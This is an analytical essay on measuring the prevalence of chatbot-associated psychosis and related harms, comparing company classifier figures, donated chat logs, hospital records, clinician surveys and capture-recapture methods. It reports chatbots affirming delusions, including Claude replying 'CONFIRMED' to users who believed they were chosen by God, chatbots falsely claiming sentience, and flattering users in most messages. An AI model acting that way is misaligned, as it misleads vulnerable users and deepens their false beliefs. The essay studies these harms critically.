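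In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people with chatbot-related delusions. They then checked by hand every message the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal (85%) and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent (62%). They had set a high threshold for flagging to avoid false positives, the opposite of OpenAI's choice.

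Twelve false flags for suicidal thoughts is a very low error rate, about one per 16,000 user messages if users wrote about half of the messages. But if the same classifier were applied to ordinary people who send 20 messages a week, it would wrongly flag about 0.12% of those people every week, close to the 0.15% that OpenAI reported. The real figure would probably be lower, since requests for recipes are harder to mistake for suicidal thoughts than the messages of people in a delusional spiral. Still, most of the classifier's flags could be wrong among ordinary users, even though 85% are right among people in serious trouble.

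Reading messages or conversations separately can also miss cases. In its May 2026 update, OpenAI acknowledged that warning signs may be spread over several conversations, and that a later one may look harmless to a reader who doesn't know about the earlier ones. The company now has a model write safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. If OpenAI also used these notes to count affected users, the measured rate would probably rise even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

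### Anthropic's conversation rates

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published rates per conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment". They used the term for conversations that leave users holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. A small AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

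The scale that comes closest to measuring AI-associated psychosis is "reality distortion potential". About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) was rated severe, meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. In some of these, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to users who described being stalked by intelligence agencies or chosen by God.

That rate is very close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two measure different things. OpenAI counted people who showed possible symptoms, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot did something wrong. If a user announced that he was a prophet and Claude gently disagreed, that might count in OpenAI's measure but not in theirs. If Claude made up a source for someone's essay, the reverse could be true.

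Sharma and colleagues also looked for "actualised" distortion, where the conversation contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on it. They found this in 0.048% of conversations. Users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and prepared public announcements, and most still held the belief. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate, because people can act on a false belief without ever mentioning it to Claude. But false positives could make the figure too high, and a reader of the log can't always tell whether a belief is false, such as a user's belief that an ex-husband is stalking them.

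The estimate also depends heavily on the severity cutoff. At least 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe reality distortion potential, which is 0.48% of the sample and six times the severe rate. A moderate rating covers validating "questionable beliefs", which could include much ordinary politeness.

More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is an easy test to pass when severe cases are rare. On a random sample of conversations, a model that rated everything "mild" would pass, because human ratings of "none", "mild" and "moderate" are all within one level of "mild". The first model retained almost 90% of conversations with at least moderate signs of a problem, so at least a tenth were lost before the larger model could rate them. There were also false positives. Among the conversations that seemed to show users submitting to Claude as their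 "master", 15 to 20 involved phrases such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or in Claude's own replies. Sharma and colleagues say that their results are not high-precision estimates.

An earlier Anthropic study, from 2025, measured how often people turn to Claude for emotional support, advice or companionship. It started from about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as "affective". Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

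The 2.9% rate is a share of conversations, so it doesn't show how many users seek emotional support from Claude. If every user did so in one of every 35 conversations, the rate would still be 2.9%. So the low figure is compatible with surveys in which around 30% of adults report some companion use. Many of them probably use a chatbot mostly for work and only occasionally to talk about a bad day.

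Severe cases have the same problem, and the share of users affected could be higher or lower than the share of conversations. If 100,000 users average ten conversations each in a week, they have a million in total, of which 760 are severe at a rate of 0.076%. If each severe conversation comes from a different person, 0.76% of users are affected, but if each affected user has 20, only 38 people are affected, or 0.038%. Researchers can find out which only by linking conversations to accounts, which Sharma and colleagues did not do, for privacy reasons.

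The rate per conversation also depends on how much people use the chatbot for other purposes. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations and had very little disempowerment potential, while about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate level. If the number of coding conversations doubled and nothing else changed, the overall rate would fall by more than a quarter, although the same number of people would be affected. For the same reason, a difference between Claude's rate and a companion app's would mainly reflect how much less people use companion apps to write software.

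The published data also can't show whether the problem is growing. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 older conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and found that moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But the sample includes only people who chose to give feedback, and the mix of people who did so may have changed over the year. For example, as Claude got better at routine tasks, other users would have had fewer failed answers to complain about, which could have raised the share of harmful conversations in the sample.

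Complaints are a poor way to find reality distortion, because people don't report conversations that pleased them. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with reality distortion potential, and also to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief.

### Logs that users donate

Researchers outside the companies depend on people who agree to share their conversations. Moore and colleagues advertised for volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026, and received more logs from the Human Line Project and through journalists. They excluded eight non-English logs, logs in formats that were hard to process, and logs with no evidence of delusions. The remaining 19 logs contained 4,761 conversations.

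Moore and colleagues limited their final sample to participants who had delusional messages, so the study can describe what happens in these conversations but can't give a rate among users. They coded 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional and found that the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages.

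Without logs from unharmed users, it is hard to tell which of these patterns are connected with delusions. More than 70% of chatbot messages flattered or affirmed the participants, but chatbots may flatter everyone nearly as much. The link between romance and long conversations is also hard to interpret, because affection may keep people talking or people may become affectionate after talking for hours.

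Donors are also unusual among people who have been harmed. They must have heard about the study, kept their chats and been willing to let strangers read them. Most would also need to have realised that something went wrong. Relatives can donate logs too (one participant had died by suicide), but only if they have access to the account.

These logs could still help correct the companies' figures. OpenAI could run its classifier on them and publish how many of the 19 people it flags. If it flagged all 19, its recall for cases like these would probably be at least 85%. Shorter or less blatant cases would be harder to detect, so the share flagged would be closer to an upper limit on recall for affected users in general.

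Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, combined logs with a survey. They questioned 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and 237 of them also donated chat histories, with 4,664 sessions in all. The results depended heavily on how the researchers measured companionship:

| Measure | Share showing companionship |
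|---|---|
| Named companionship as their main use | 11.8% of those surveyed |
| Used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their chatbot | 51.0% of those surveyed |
| Had at least one companionship conversation in their logs | 92.9% of donors |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship is more common in practice than people's explicit answers suggest. They may well be right, but they count anyone with at least one companionship conversation, which is a very generous measure. Donors shared about 20 sessions each, so if the AI model used to classify sessions mistakenly labeled 5% of them as companionship, it would find at least one such session for 64% of people who had none. The questions also differ, since someone can use Character.AI mainly for entertainment and still call a character a friend.

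Role-play makes the logs even harder to interpret. The researchers found romantic role-play in 68.0% of the donated sessions and dark or illicit role-play in 30.7%. A woman who tells a vampire character that she can't live without him may be dependent on the app, or she may be writing fiction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companion-like talk can be part of a narrative. Moore and colleagues revised their classifier many times to distinguish role-play from sincere statements, and it still made mistakes.

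Donation could bias these figures in either direction. Suppose 100 of the 1,131 users were in serious trouble, and 10% of them donated their logs, compared with 22% of everyone else. There would be about 237 donors, as in the study, but only 4% of them would be in trouble, compared with 9% of everyone surveyed. Because all the users answered the survey, researchers can compare donors with non-donors and adjust for the differences. They can't adjust for anything the survey didn't cover, and donors might also delete their most embarrassing chats before donating.

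The survey measured how people were doing outside the chat, which logs alone can't show. Users who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being than other users. But people with smaller social networks were also more likely to seek companionship, so this difference doesn't show that the chatbots made users unhappy. The sample is also far too small to study rare harms.

### What the logs leave out

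Even a perfect classifier with access to every conversation would miss harm that doesn't appear in the text. The man who became manic after taking psilocybin slept about five hours in six nights, but a chat log would show that only if he mentioned it. When a user stops typing, the log doesn't show whether they were admitted to hospital or got bored. People also use euphemisms for suicide, and some never mention it.

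Many people use more than one chatbot, and each company sees only the conversations with its own. Someone might discuss a cosmic mission with ChatGPT and then ask Claude to check it. Both companies could then count the same person, or the signs could be spread too thinly for either to notice. Accounts also don't match people exactly, since families share them and some people have several.

A company's logs can give a very different picture of harm from its users' experiences, as they have on social media. Meta publishes a "prevalence" figure, which estimates the share of content views that involve material breaking its rules. For the third quarter of 2021, it put bullying and harassment at 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram. In an internal survey the same year, about 28% of Instagram users said they had seen bullying there in the past seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering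 director who had worked on the survey, later argued publicly that the published metric gave a misleading picture of users' experiences.

Both numbers could be accurate. If 0.055% of views involve bullying, someone who sees 600 posts in a week has a 28% chance of seeing at least one that involves bullying. Users also count some things as bullying that Meta's rules allow, and some people in any survey answer carelessly. But a reader who sees only "0.05%" will probably conclude that hardly anyone encounters bullying.

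Chatbots have a similar gap. OpenAI flagged 0.07% of weekly users for possible psychosis or mania, while in the Elon survey about 4% of internet-using adults said that a bot at times makes them feel less in touch with reality. The two figures are compatible because the survey figure isn't limited to a single week and covers much milder experiences. A company could investigate the gap by surveying a random sample of its users and, with their permission, comparing their answers with their logs. This would show how many users who report a bad experience were not flagged, and how many flagged users say they are fine.

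### What companies choose to publish

The main argument for relying on companies is that they have far more data. Moore and colleagues had 19 usable logs after five months of recruitment, while Anthropic had 1.5 million conversations from about a week. Another argument is privacy. Sharma and colleagues worked from ratings and summaries written by AI models, and say that nobody viewed user data without permission. Giving outside researchers the raw conversations would expose people at their most vulnerable.

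But the companies also have a stake in the results. OpenAI reported in February that a California court had combined multiple mental health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) adds that several states subpoenaed the company over user safety while it was preparing to sell stock to the public. Mills Rodrigo points out that chatbot companies also have a financial incentive to keep people on their platforms as long as possible.

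The company's conflict of interest doesn't mean that its October 2025 figures are too low. They led to headlines about a million people a week discussing suicide, and a company trying to reassure investors would be unlikely to invent figures like that. The conflict probably has more influence on which figures are published. A company can choose the definition and the threshold, and it can decide not to repeat an analysis that attracted bad publicity.

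OpenAI's figures on teenagers show how much the choice of measure matters. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) argued for teenage access partly on the grounds that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. The same teenagers may also use it for companionship. In October, the company reported that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that less than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average would still be under 15 minutes if 2% of teenagers spent four hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent ten minutes, so it is a poor guide to how long the heaviest users spend.

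The October report also said that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or left within five minutes, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work. Without a comparison group that saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway. OpenAI controls the software and could easily run that comparison.

Legislators have begun to require some disclosure. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. New York's law on AI companions has no similar reporting requirements, according to Mills Rodrigo.

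A count of referrals will be hard to turn into a rate, because it has no denominator and one person might receive ten referrals in an evening. The count also depends as much on the chatbot's behaviour as on the users'. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of cases where users expressed suicidal thoughts. If a company raised that to 100%, its referrals could nearly double without any more users being suicidal, and the safer chatbot would look worse in the state's records. The count also leaves out psychosis and dependence.

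Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers through secure repositories, and to let others inspect their methods. Anthropic has partly done this by publishing the prompts it used to classify conversations, which other companies could run on their own traffic. If OpenAI stated how many of 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users its clinicians judged to be true cases, readers could estimate how many of the 560,000 were false alarms.

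## Clinical records, support groups and incident reports

Clinical records hold much of what chat logs leave out, such as diagnoses and hospital stays. But they cover only patients and contain only what somebody wrote down. A researcher can count a case only if someone notices that a person is unwell, the person reaches care, a clinician learns about the chatbot and records it, and the researcher's search finds that record.

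### Where cases drop out

Families may notice the illness but not the chatbot. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old British girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week of insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. After confiscating her phone, her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. If they had let her keep the phone, the hospital might have recorded a psychosis and no chatbot. (She also had a fever, so a physical illness was another possible cause.)

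Many affected people may never reach a hospital. Only about a fifth of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed mentioned an admission, although some people in the other accounts may have seen a doctor or therapist.

Patients in treatment can also keep their chatbot use to themselves. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission. Six weeks into drug treatment he had improved little, and his parents reported that he had become secretive and was spending most evenings alone with an AI. A search of the notes from his first appointments would probably have found no mention of the AI. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that other patients mention the chatbot but don't disclose what they told it, which makes it hard for a clinician to judge whether it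 contributed to a delusion.

Clinicians also rarely mention chatbots in their notes. When Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group searched Danish psychiatric records, only 126 of 53,974 patients had a note containing the word "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or a misspelling of either. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people had used chatbots for their mental health. Even if only a tenth of the Danish patients had done so, clinicians recorded it for at most one in 43 of those users.

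These losses multiply. Suppose clinicians learn about the chatbot in 30% of cases and write it down in 70% of those, and the search finds 80% of the notes. Researchers will count about 17% of the cases among the hospital's patients, so the true rate in that group will be about six times the published one. If half of all affected people also go unnoticed or never seek care, the count will include only about 8% of the cases in the community.

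Those percentages are invented, but a hospital could measure the effect of asking. It could randomly choose some clinics to ask every new patient about chatbots for six months, then compare their recorded rate with that of the other clinics. If the rate were five times as high in the clinics that asked, ordinary notes would be missing at least four in five cases.

### The Vanderbilt records

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt searched their records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. John Torous, by contrast, told the Harvard Gazette that the wave of patients he expected in Boston never came. Hospitals that have noticed cases are more likely to search for more. Vanderbilt may therefore have more cases than a typical hospital, or staff who are more alert to them.

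Bergson and colleagues searched progress notes, which clinicians write as they treat a patient, from December 2022 to mid-April 2026. Their keywords included "ChatGPT" and "AI", according to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and two raters read the notes and discarded irrelevant matches. That left 187 encounters with 73 patients. The raters divided the patients into the groups described earlier: 28 whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened, 17 with neutral use, and 28 with delusions about AI but no documented use. The raters agreed 86% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. This is decent consistency, but both raters could still be wrong about a patient if the note they read was incomplete.

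The 28 cases are 0.013% of the 215,712 people who received mental health care. Only the cases had to have a psychosis diagnosis, although Bergson and colleagues describe the rate as conditional on one. The denominator also includes patients treated for anxiety, insomnia or other conditions. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among them would be 0.26%, or 1 in 385. The diagnosis requirement also excludes suicidal crises, dependence, and mania without psychotic symptoms.

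Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users and eight of the 28 with delusions about AI but no documented use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that such patients are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

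That is plausible, but the way clinicians take notes could also produce some of this pattern. A clinician meeting someone with a new psychosis takes a full history and looks for a cause. A clinician who has treated a patient's schizophrenia for ten years has less reason to ask what triggered the latest relapse, and may record chatbot use only if the patient mentions it.

A first psychotic episode also doesn't mean the person was previously well. Of the 28 patients, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. This helps explain why the raters classed only three as "catalyst" cases, which require a previously healthy person, and 18 (64%) as "amplifier" cases. In another six, AI had become the focus of the delusion. Torous and two co-authors devised these categories, and nobody has clinically validated them as a rating system.

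Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases appear in the records after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. About 57% of the study period came after that release, so about 16 cases would have come after it if they were spread evenly over time. But growing chatbot use and clinicians' greater awareness of AI psychosis could also explain some of the increase. The notes name ChatGPT in only 15 cases, and the published counts don't show which version those patients used.

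### The Danish records

Østergaard's group studied everyone who had contact with the public psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, which ChatGPT had suggested. The search would have missed a note that mentioned only "AI", Replika or Character.AI. Two assessors read the 181 matching notes for signs that chatbot use may have contributed to a patient's symptoms.

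They identified 38 such patients. Eleven had delusions, six were suicidal or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. Smaller numbers had mania, obsessions or other problems. The researchers could not publish details because doing so might have identified patients. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

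| | Vanderbilt | Central Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 215,712 | 53,974 |
| Period | December 2022 to April 2026 | September 2022 to June 2025 |
| Diagnosis required | Psychotic disorder | None |
| Patients counted | 28 (0.013%) | 38 (0.070%) |
| Of these, classed under delusions or psychosis | 28 (0.013%) | 11 (0.020%) |

The Danish rate is five times Vanderbilt's, mainly because the two studies defined cases differently. For delusions alone, the Danish rate is about one and a half times Vanderbilt's. The Danish assessors also counted cases in which a chatbot had become the object of a delusion, and adding Vanderbilt's 28 patients with delusions about AI would raise its rate to 0.026%. Clinicians in the two studies therefore documented such cases at roughly similar rates. Both studies would miss a patient whom nobody asked about chatbots, so the similar rates are weak evidence of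 how often the cases occur.

The Danish data have the advantage of coming from services that cover a known population, about 1.4 million people. The 38 patients are one in 37,000 inhabitants over nearly three years, and the 11 with delusions are one in 127,000. Østergaard calls the cases the "tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, and he is probably right that there are more. But there is no way to tell from the records how many more, and his group warns against reading the figures as an incidence rate. Some of the 38 might have had the same symptoms without a chatbot.

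Mentions of chatbots in the notes increased over the period, as did entries describing potential harm. Aarhus University quotes Østergaard as saying that part of the increase in harmful cases probably reflects greater awareness among staff.

Neither hospital system had the patients' chat logs. López González describes plans by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford to compare such logs with treatment records. That would show whether delusions appeared in the chats before anyone noted symptoms. It would also give some idea of how much clinicians leave out of the records, at least for patients willing to share their logs.

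### Asking clinicians what they have seen

Surveys of clinicians can capture conversations that therapists remember but never recorded. As second-hand reporters, clinicians are better than relatives at recognising a delusion, but they usually see the patient for only an hour or so at a time.

In April 2026 the American Psychological Association (APA) invited a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed US psychologists to answer an online survey, and 1,242 did. The APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 36% had patients who were becoming dependent on a chatbot to some degree, and 15% had seen delusions or "distorted thinking" develop. Both percentages exclude many of the respondents. According to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, the 36% is a share of only those psychologists whose patients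 use AI for therapy or companionship.

The 15% is the share of psychologists who reported at least one affected patient, not the share of chatbot-using patients who became delusional. The "know someone" formula can convert it into a rate among patients if we know how many patients each psychologist had in mind. If each had 50 in mind, 15% implies that about 1 patient in 310 was affected. If each had 200 in mind, it implies about 1 in 1,230.

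The share of psychologists who have ever seen a case would also rise every year even if the rate among patients stayed the same. If 15% of psychologists see a case in one year and then take on entirely new patients, about 28% will have seen one after two years.

These implied rates are well above Vanderbilt's 1 in 7,700. Psychologists may know about cases that never reach the notes, and "distorted thinking" is much broader than psychosis. The low response rate could matter as much as either. Only 6.3% of the sample completed the survey, and psychologists with a striking case had more reason to respond. If they were three times as likely to respond as their colleagues, the true share of psychologists with such a case would be about 5.6% rather than 15%.

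*The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, from JMIR Publications, reports a smaller survey of the society's members. Of the 93 who answered whether they had treated anyone whose "beliefs or symptoms were influenced by interactions with AI or chatbots", 31 said yes. The published summary describes those 31 more broadly, as having encountered someone using AI for mental health purposes, which would include a patient who asked ChatGPT for breathing exercises. The summary also counts cases known through a close colleague, so several respondents could have reported the same patient. Members of a digital psychiatry society may well hear more about chatbots than other clinicians do.

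Individual clinicians sometimes report both how many cases they have seen and how many people they have evaluated. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises New York Times interviews with more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento said that chatbots had intensified delusions in two of about 30 people she had evaluated over violent felony charges in the past year. That is about 7% of a group whom the courts already had reason to send to a psychiatrist. With only two cases, the sampling interval runs from about 1% to 22%. Reporters are also more likely to quote a psychiatrist who has seen two such defendants than one who has seen none.

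### What voluntary reports can do

Support groups and incident databases rely on people who choose to come forward. Drug regulators have decades of experience with this kind of evidence, because doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects. The reports have no reliable denominator, but they can reveal a problem that nobody had looked for.

One method is to compare the mix of complaints about different drugs. If 5% of reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of reports about all other drugs, investigators have a reason to look into it, even if they don't know how many people took the drug. The comparison can't show whether the drug damages the liver, or how often, so they follow it up with studies of patient records or trials.

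Most drug side effects never reach the regulator. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies that measured under-reporting, usually by comparing the reports with cases found through closer monitoring. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Serious reactions went unreported about as often, with a median of 95%.

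If 94% of cases go unreported, the true number is about 17 times the number reported. Even in the middle half of the studies, where 82% to 98% of cases go unreported, the multiplier ranges from about 5.6 to 50, a ninefold difference.

The reporting rate varies even more between individual places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. These illnesses are too severe to overlook, so the gap must come largely from whether anyone linked them to a drug and filled in a form.

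Publicity can change the number of reports far more than any change in the harm does. In 2007 the maker of a thyroid drug sold in New Zealand changed its inactive ingredients but not the active one. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie wrote in the BMJ in 2009 that the authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in the 30 years before the change and about 1,400 in the 18 months after it, amid heavy media coverage. Some patients may have had real trouble with the new tablets, but we can't estimate how many from the rise in reports.

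### Support-group files, lawsuits and incident databases

Reporting of chatbot harms is less organised than reporting of drug side effects. In October 2025 two writers in Psychiatric Times (2025) knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. The closest equivalent to a file of side-effect reports is the almost 450 accounts collected by the Human Line Project, a Canadian support group. The drug-safety multiplier of 17, which would give about 7,500 cases, cannot be assumed to apply to these accounts, because it describes doctors and patients reporting to established national systems. The share of affected people who have heard of the Human Line Project is unknown.

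The accounts can still provide leads. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, but that may only reflect how many people use it. It would be more useful to compare the share of each chatbot's complaints that involve delusions. If one chatbot had a larger share than another, and the two companies had similar users and press coverage, someone should investigate.

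Lawsuits provide much better evidence about individual cases, because the parties can obtain complete chat logs and question witnesses under oath. But lawsuits are even less representative. To sue, a family needs a serious injury, a lawyer willing to take the case, and a company that can pay. Parents whose son has died may sue, while a woman who spent a year absorbed in an AI relationship and then lost interest probably won't. The number of lawsuits also depends on lawyers' decisions. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the combined California cases said they intended to file more, and a jump in filings would not show that more people had been harmed that month.

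Several news articles can describe the same case. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviewed 71 articles that described only 36 separate cases, so counting articles would have roughly doubled the total. A famous case can inflate the count further by generating hundreds more articles.

AI incident databases often start from such news coverage, so an entry need not correspond to one person. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), a single entry in its incident monitor, covers the whole Danish study. A count of entries would therefore treat the 38 patients as one incident, the same as an entry about one person. The entry also states that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions", although Østergaard's group stressed that their study did not establish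 cause. Such a database is useful for finding cases to read about, but its total mostly reflects what newspapers published and how the database's software grouped the articles.

### Capture-recapture

No list of chatbot cases is complete, but researchers can sometimes compare two lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Ecologists developed this method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

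Suppose a hospital in one city has a list of 60 people with AI-associated psychosis, a support group has a list of 40, and 12 people are on both. The hospital's list includes 12 of the support group's 40 members, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of everyone affected, its 60 patients are 30% of 200 people. In general,

estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both

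which here is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The two lists contain 88 different people, so an estimated 112 are on neither. With an overlap of only 12, the standard error is about 43, even if everything else is right.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If the hospital refers patients to the support group, the overlap might be 24, and the estimate falls to 100. If patients who lack insight end up in hospital but would never join a support group, the overlap might be four, and the estimate rises to 600. It's impossible to tell from the lists alone which of these has happened, because independent lists could produce the same overlap from a population of a different size.

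Researchers also have to recognise the same person on both lists. If the support group uses pseudonyms and researchers find only six of the 12 matches, the estimate doubles to 400. False cases also inflate the estimate, because someone wrongly included on one list is unlikely to be on the other. If 20 of the hospital's 60 patients were not true cases and none of them was in the support group, the correct estimate would be 40 × 40 / 12, or about 133.

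### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

The best-known recent argument about the method in Britain concerns modern slavery, which is also hidden and hard to define. In 2014 Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, estimated that the UK had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims in 2013. Records from police forces, local authorities, charities and others listed 2,744, so roughly three-quarters or more of the estimated victims had not been recorded.

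Silverman used multiple systems estimation, which extends capture-recapture to more than two lists. With the extra lists, a statistical model can allow for some pairs overlapping more or less than chance would predict. The model still needs an assumption about people who are on no list, and when few people are on more than one list, as in the British data, there is little evidence for choosing between models.

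Whitehead, Jackson, Balch and Francis argued in the Journal of Human Trafficking that the lists did not meet the method's assumptions and that the estimate was unreliable. The assumptions could fail if police refer a victim they rescue to a charity, which increases the overlap between the lists. They could also fail if a charity moves someone to a safe house where the police will never come across them, which reduces the overlap.

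Silverman himself later reported that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and he developed a version of the method that gave more stable results on the data he tried. A stable estimate can still be wrong about the people on no list. Binette and Steorts proposed a partial test, which treats one list as if it were the whole population and checks whether the other lists recover its known size. Failing the test counts against a method, but even a method that passes has only been shown to work on people whom some organisation managed to find.

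The argument for the estimate is that the only alternative was the count of known victims, which everyone agreed was too low. This is a fair argument for publishing a rough figure with wide limits, but a weaker one for a range as narrow as 10,000 to 13,000. That range allows for chance variation in the lists but not for much doubt about how they relate to one another.

### Why the chatbot lists don't fit

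The existing lists of chatbot cases would break these assumptions more badly, because many draw on one another. The Human Line Project has passed chat logs to researchers, journalists write about people who contacted it or are suing, and incident databases collect the journalists' articles. Someone on one list is then much more likely to be on another, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. Clinical sources can overlap as well. Becker's Behavioral Health mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who saw seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Some or all of them may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt study.

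Other pairs of lists could hardly overlap. The Human Line Project's accounts come from 31 countries, and nobody treated only in Denmark can appear in Tennessee's records. Case definitions also differ. A man obsessed with his chatbot's consciousness might send an account to the support group but never be diagnosed with psychosis. Any real matches would be hard to find because the Human Line Project rightly removed names and contact details before giving its accounts to Morrin and colleagues, and the Danish researchers could not publish individual descriptions.

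A workable study would need at least two lists from the same place and period, with one case definition and a lawful way to match people. Denmark would be a sensible place to try because every resident has a personal identification number that appears in health records. Researchers could compare psychiatric patients with people whose family doctors had noted a chatbot-related crisis. But family doctors refer patients to psychiatrists, so researchers would have to identify and allow for those referrals. Neither list would include people who told no doctor about the chatbot, and adding lists from other clinics would not solve this.

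## Checking the estimates against one another

The lists of chatbot cases are not independent enough for capture-recapture, but a looser check is possible. Each estimate, if correct, implies roughly what the others should have found. A large mismatch means that at least one estimate is wrong or that they measure different things.

The table gives the main estimates of AI-associated psychosis. In the last column, "low" marks errors that probably make the estimate too low, and "high" marks errors that probably make it too high.

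| Source | Estimate | What counted as a case | Period | Denominator | Sample | Likely biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 1 in 8,000 | Signs of AI psychosis, as a friend or relative judged them | Ever | People close to respondents | Blog readers | Low: hidden cases, isolated people. High: loose use of the label |
| CIP | 13.7% | "Reality-distorting effects" in a close friend or partner | Not stated | Respondents | Semi-representative, online | Low: hidden cases. High: vague wording, careless answers, several contacts per respondent |
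| OpenAI | 0.07% | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in chats | One week | Weekly users | The company's own traffic | Low: symptoms nobody typed, missed cases. High: false flags |
| Vanderbilt records | 0.013% | Diagnosed psychosis that raters thought a chatbot had worsened | 3 years 4 months | Mental health patients | One medical centre | Low: chatbot use nobody recorded. High: staff had already noticed cases |
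| Central Denmark records | 0.020% | Delusions that a chatbot may have worsened | 2 years 10 months | Psychiatric patients | One region | Low: chatbot use nobody recorded. High: uncertain link to the chatbot |
| American Psychological Association | 15% | At least one patient with delusions or "distorted thinking" | Not stated | Psychologists who answered | 6.3% of those invited | Low: patients who said nothing. High: broad wording, more replies from people with a case |

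The percentages range from 0.013% to 15%, but most of that spread comes from differences in the middle columns. The researchers did not examine the affected people themselves in any of these studies.

### An accidental agreement

Vanderbilt's rate of 0.013% (1 in 7,700) is close to the reader survey's 1 in 8,000. The match is not strong confirmation, because Vanderbilt's rate is for people already in mental health care, while the reader survey's is for people of all kinds, most of whom have never seen a psychiatrist.

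Comparing Vanderbilt's count with the reader survey requires an estimate of how many adults Vanderbilt's patients represent. SAMHSA (2026), the US government's mental health and substance abuse agency, reports that 21.6% of adults received mental health treatment in 2025. At that rate, 215,712 patients correspond to about a million adults. If the reader survey is right, 125 of the million have had AI-associated psychosis. SAMHSA also reports that 67.7% of adults with a serious mental illness were in treatment. If the same share of the 125 were, Vanderbilt should have found about 85 cases, but it found 28.

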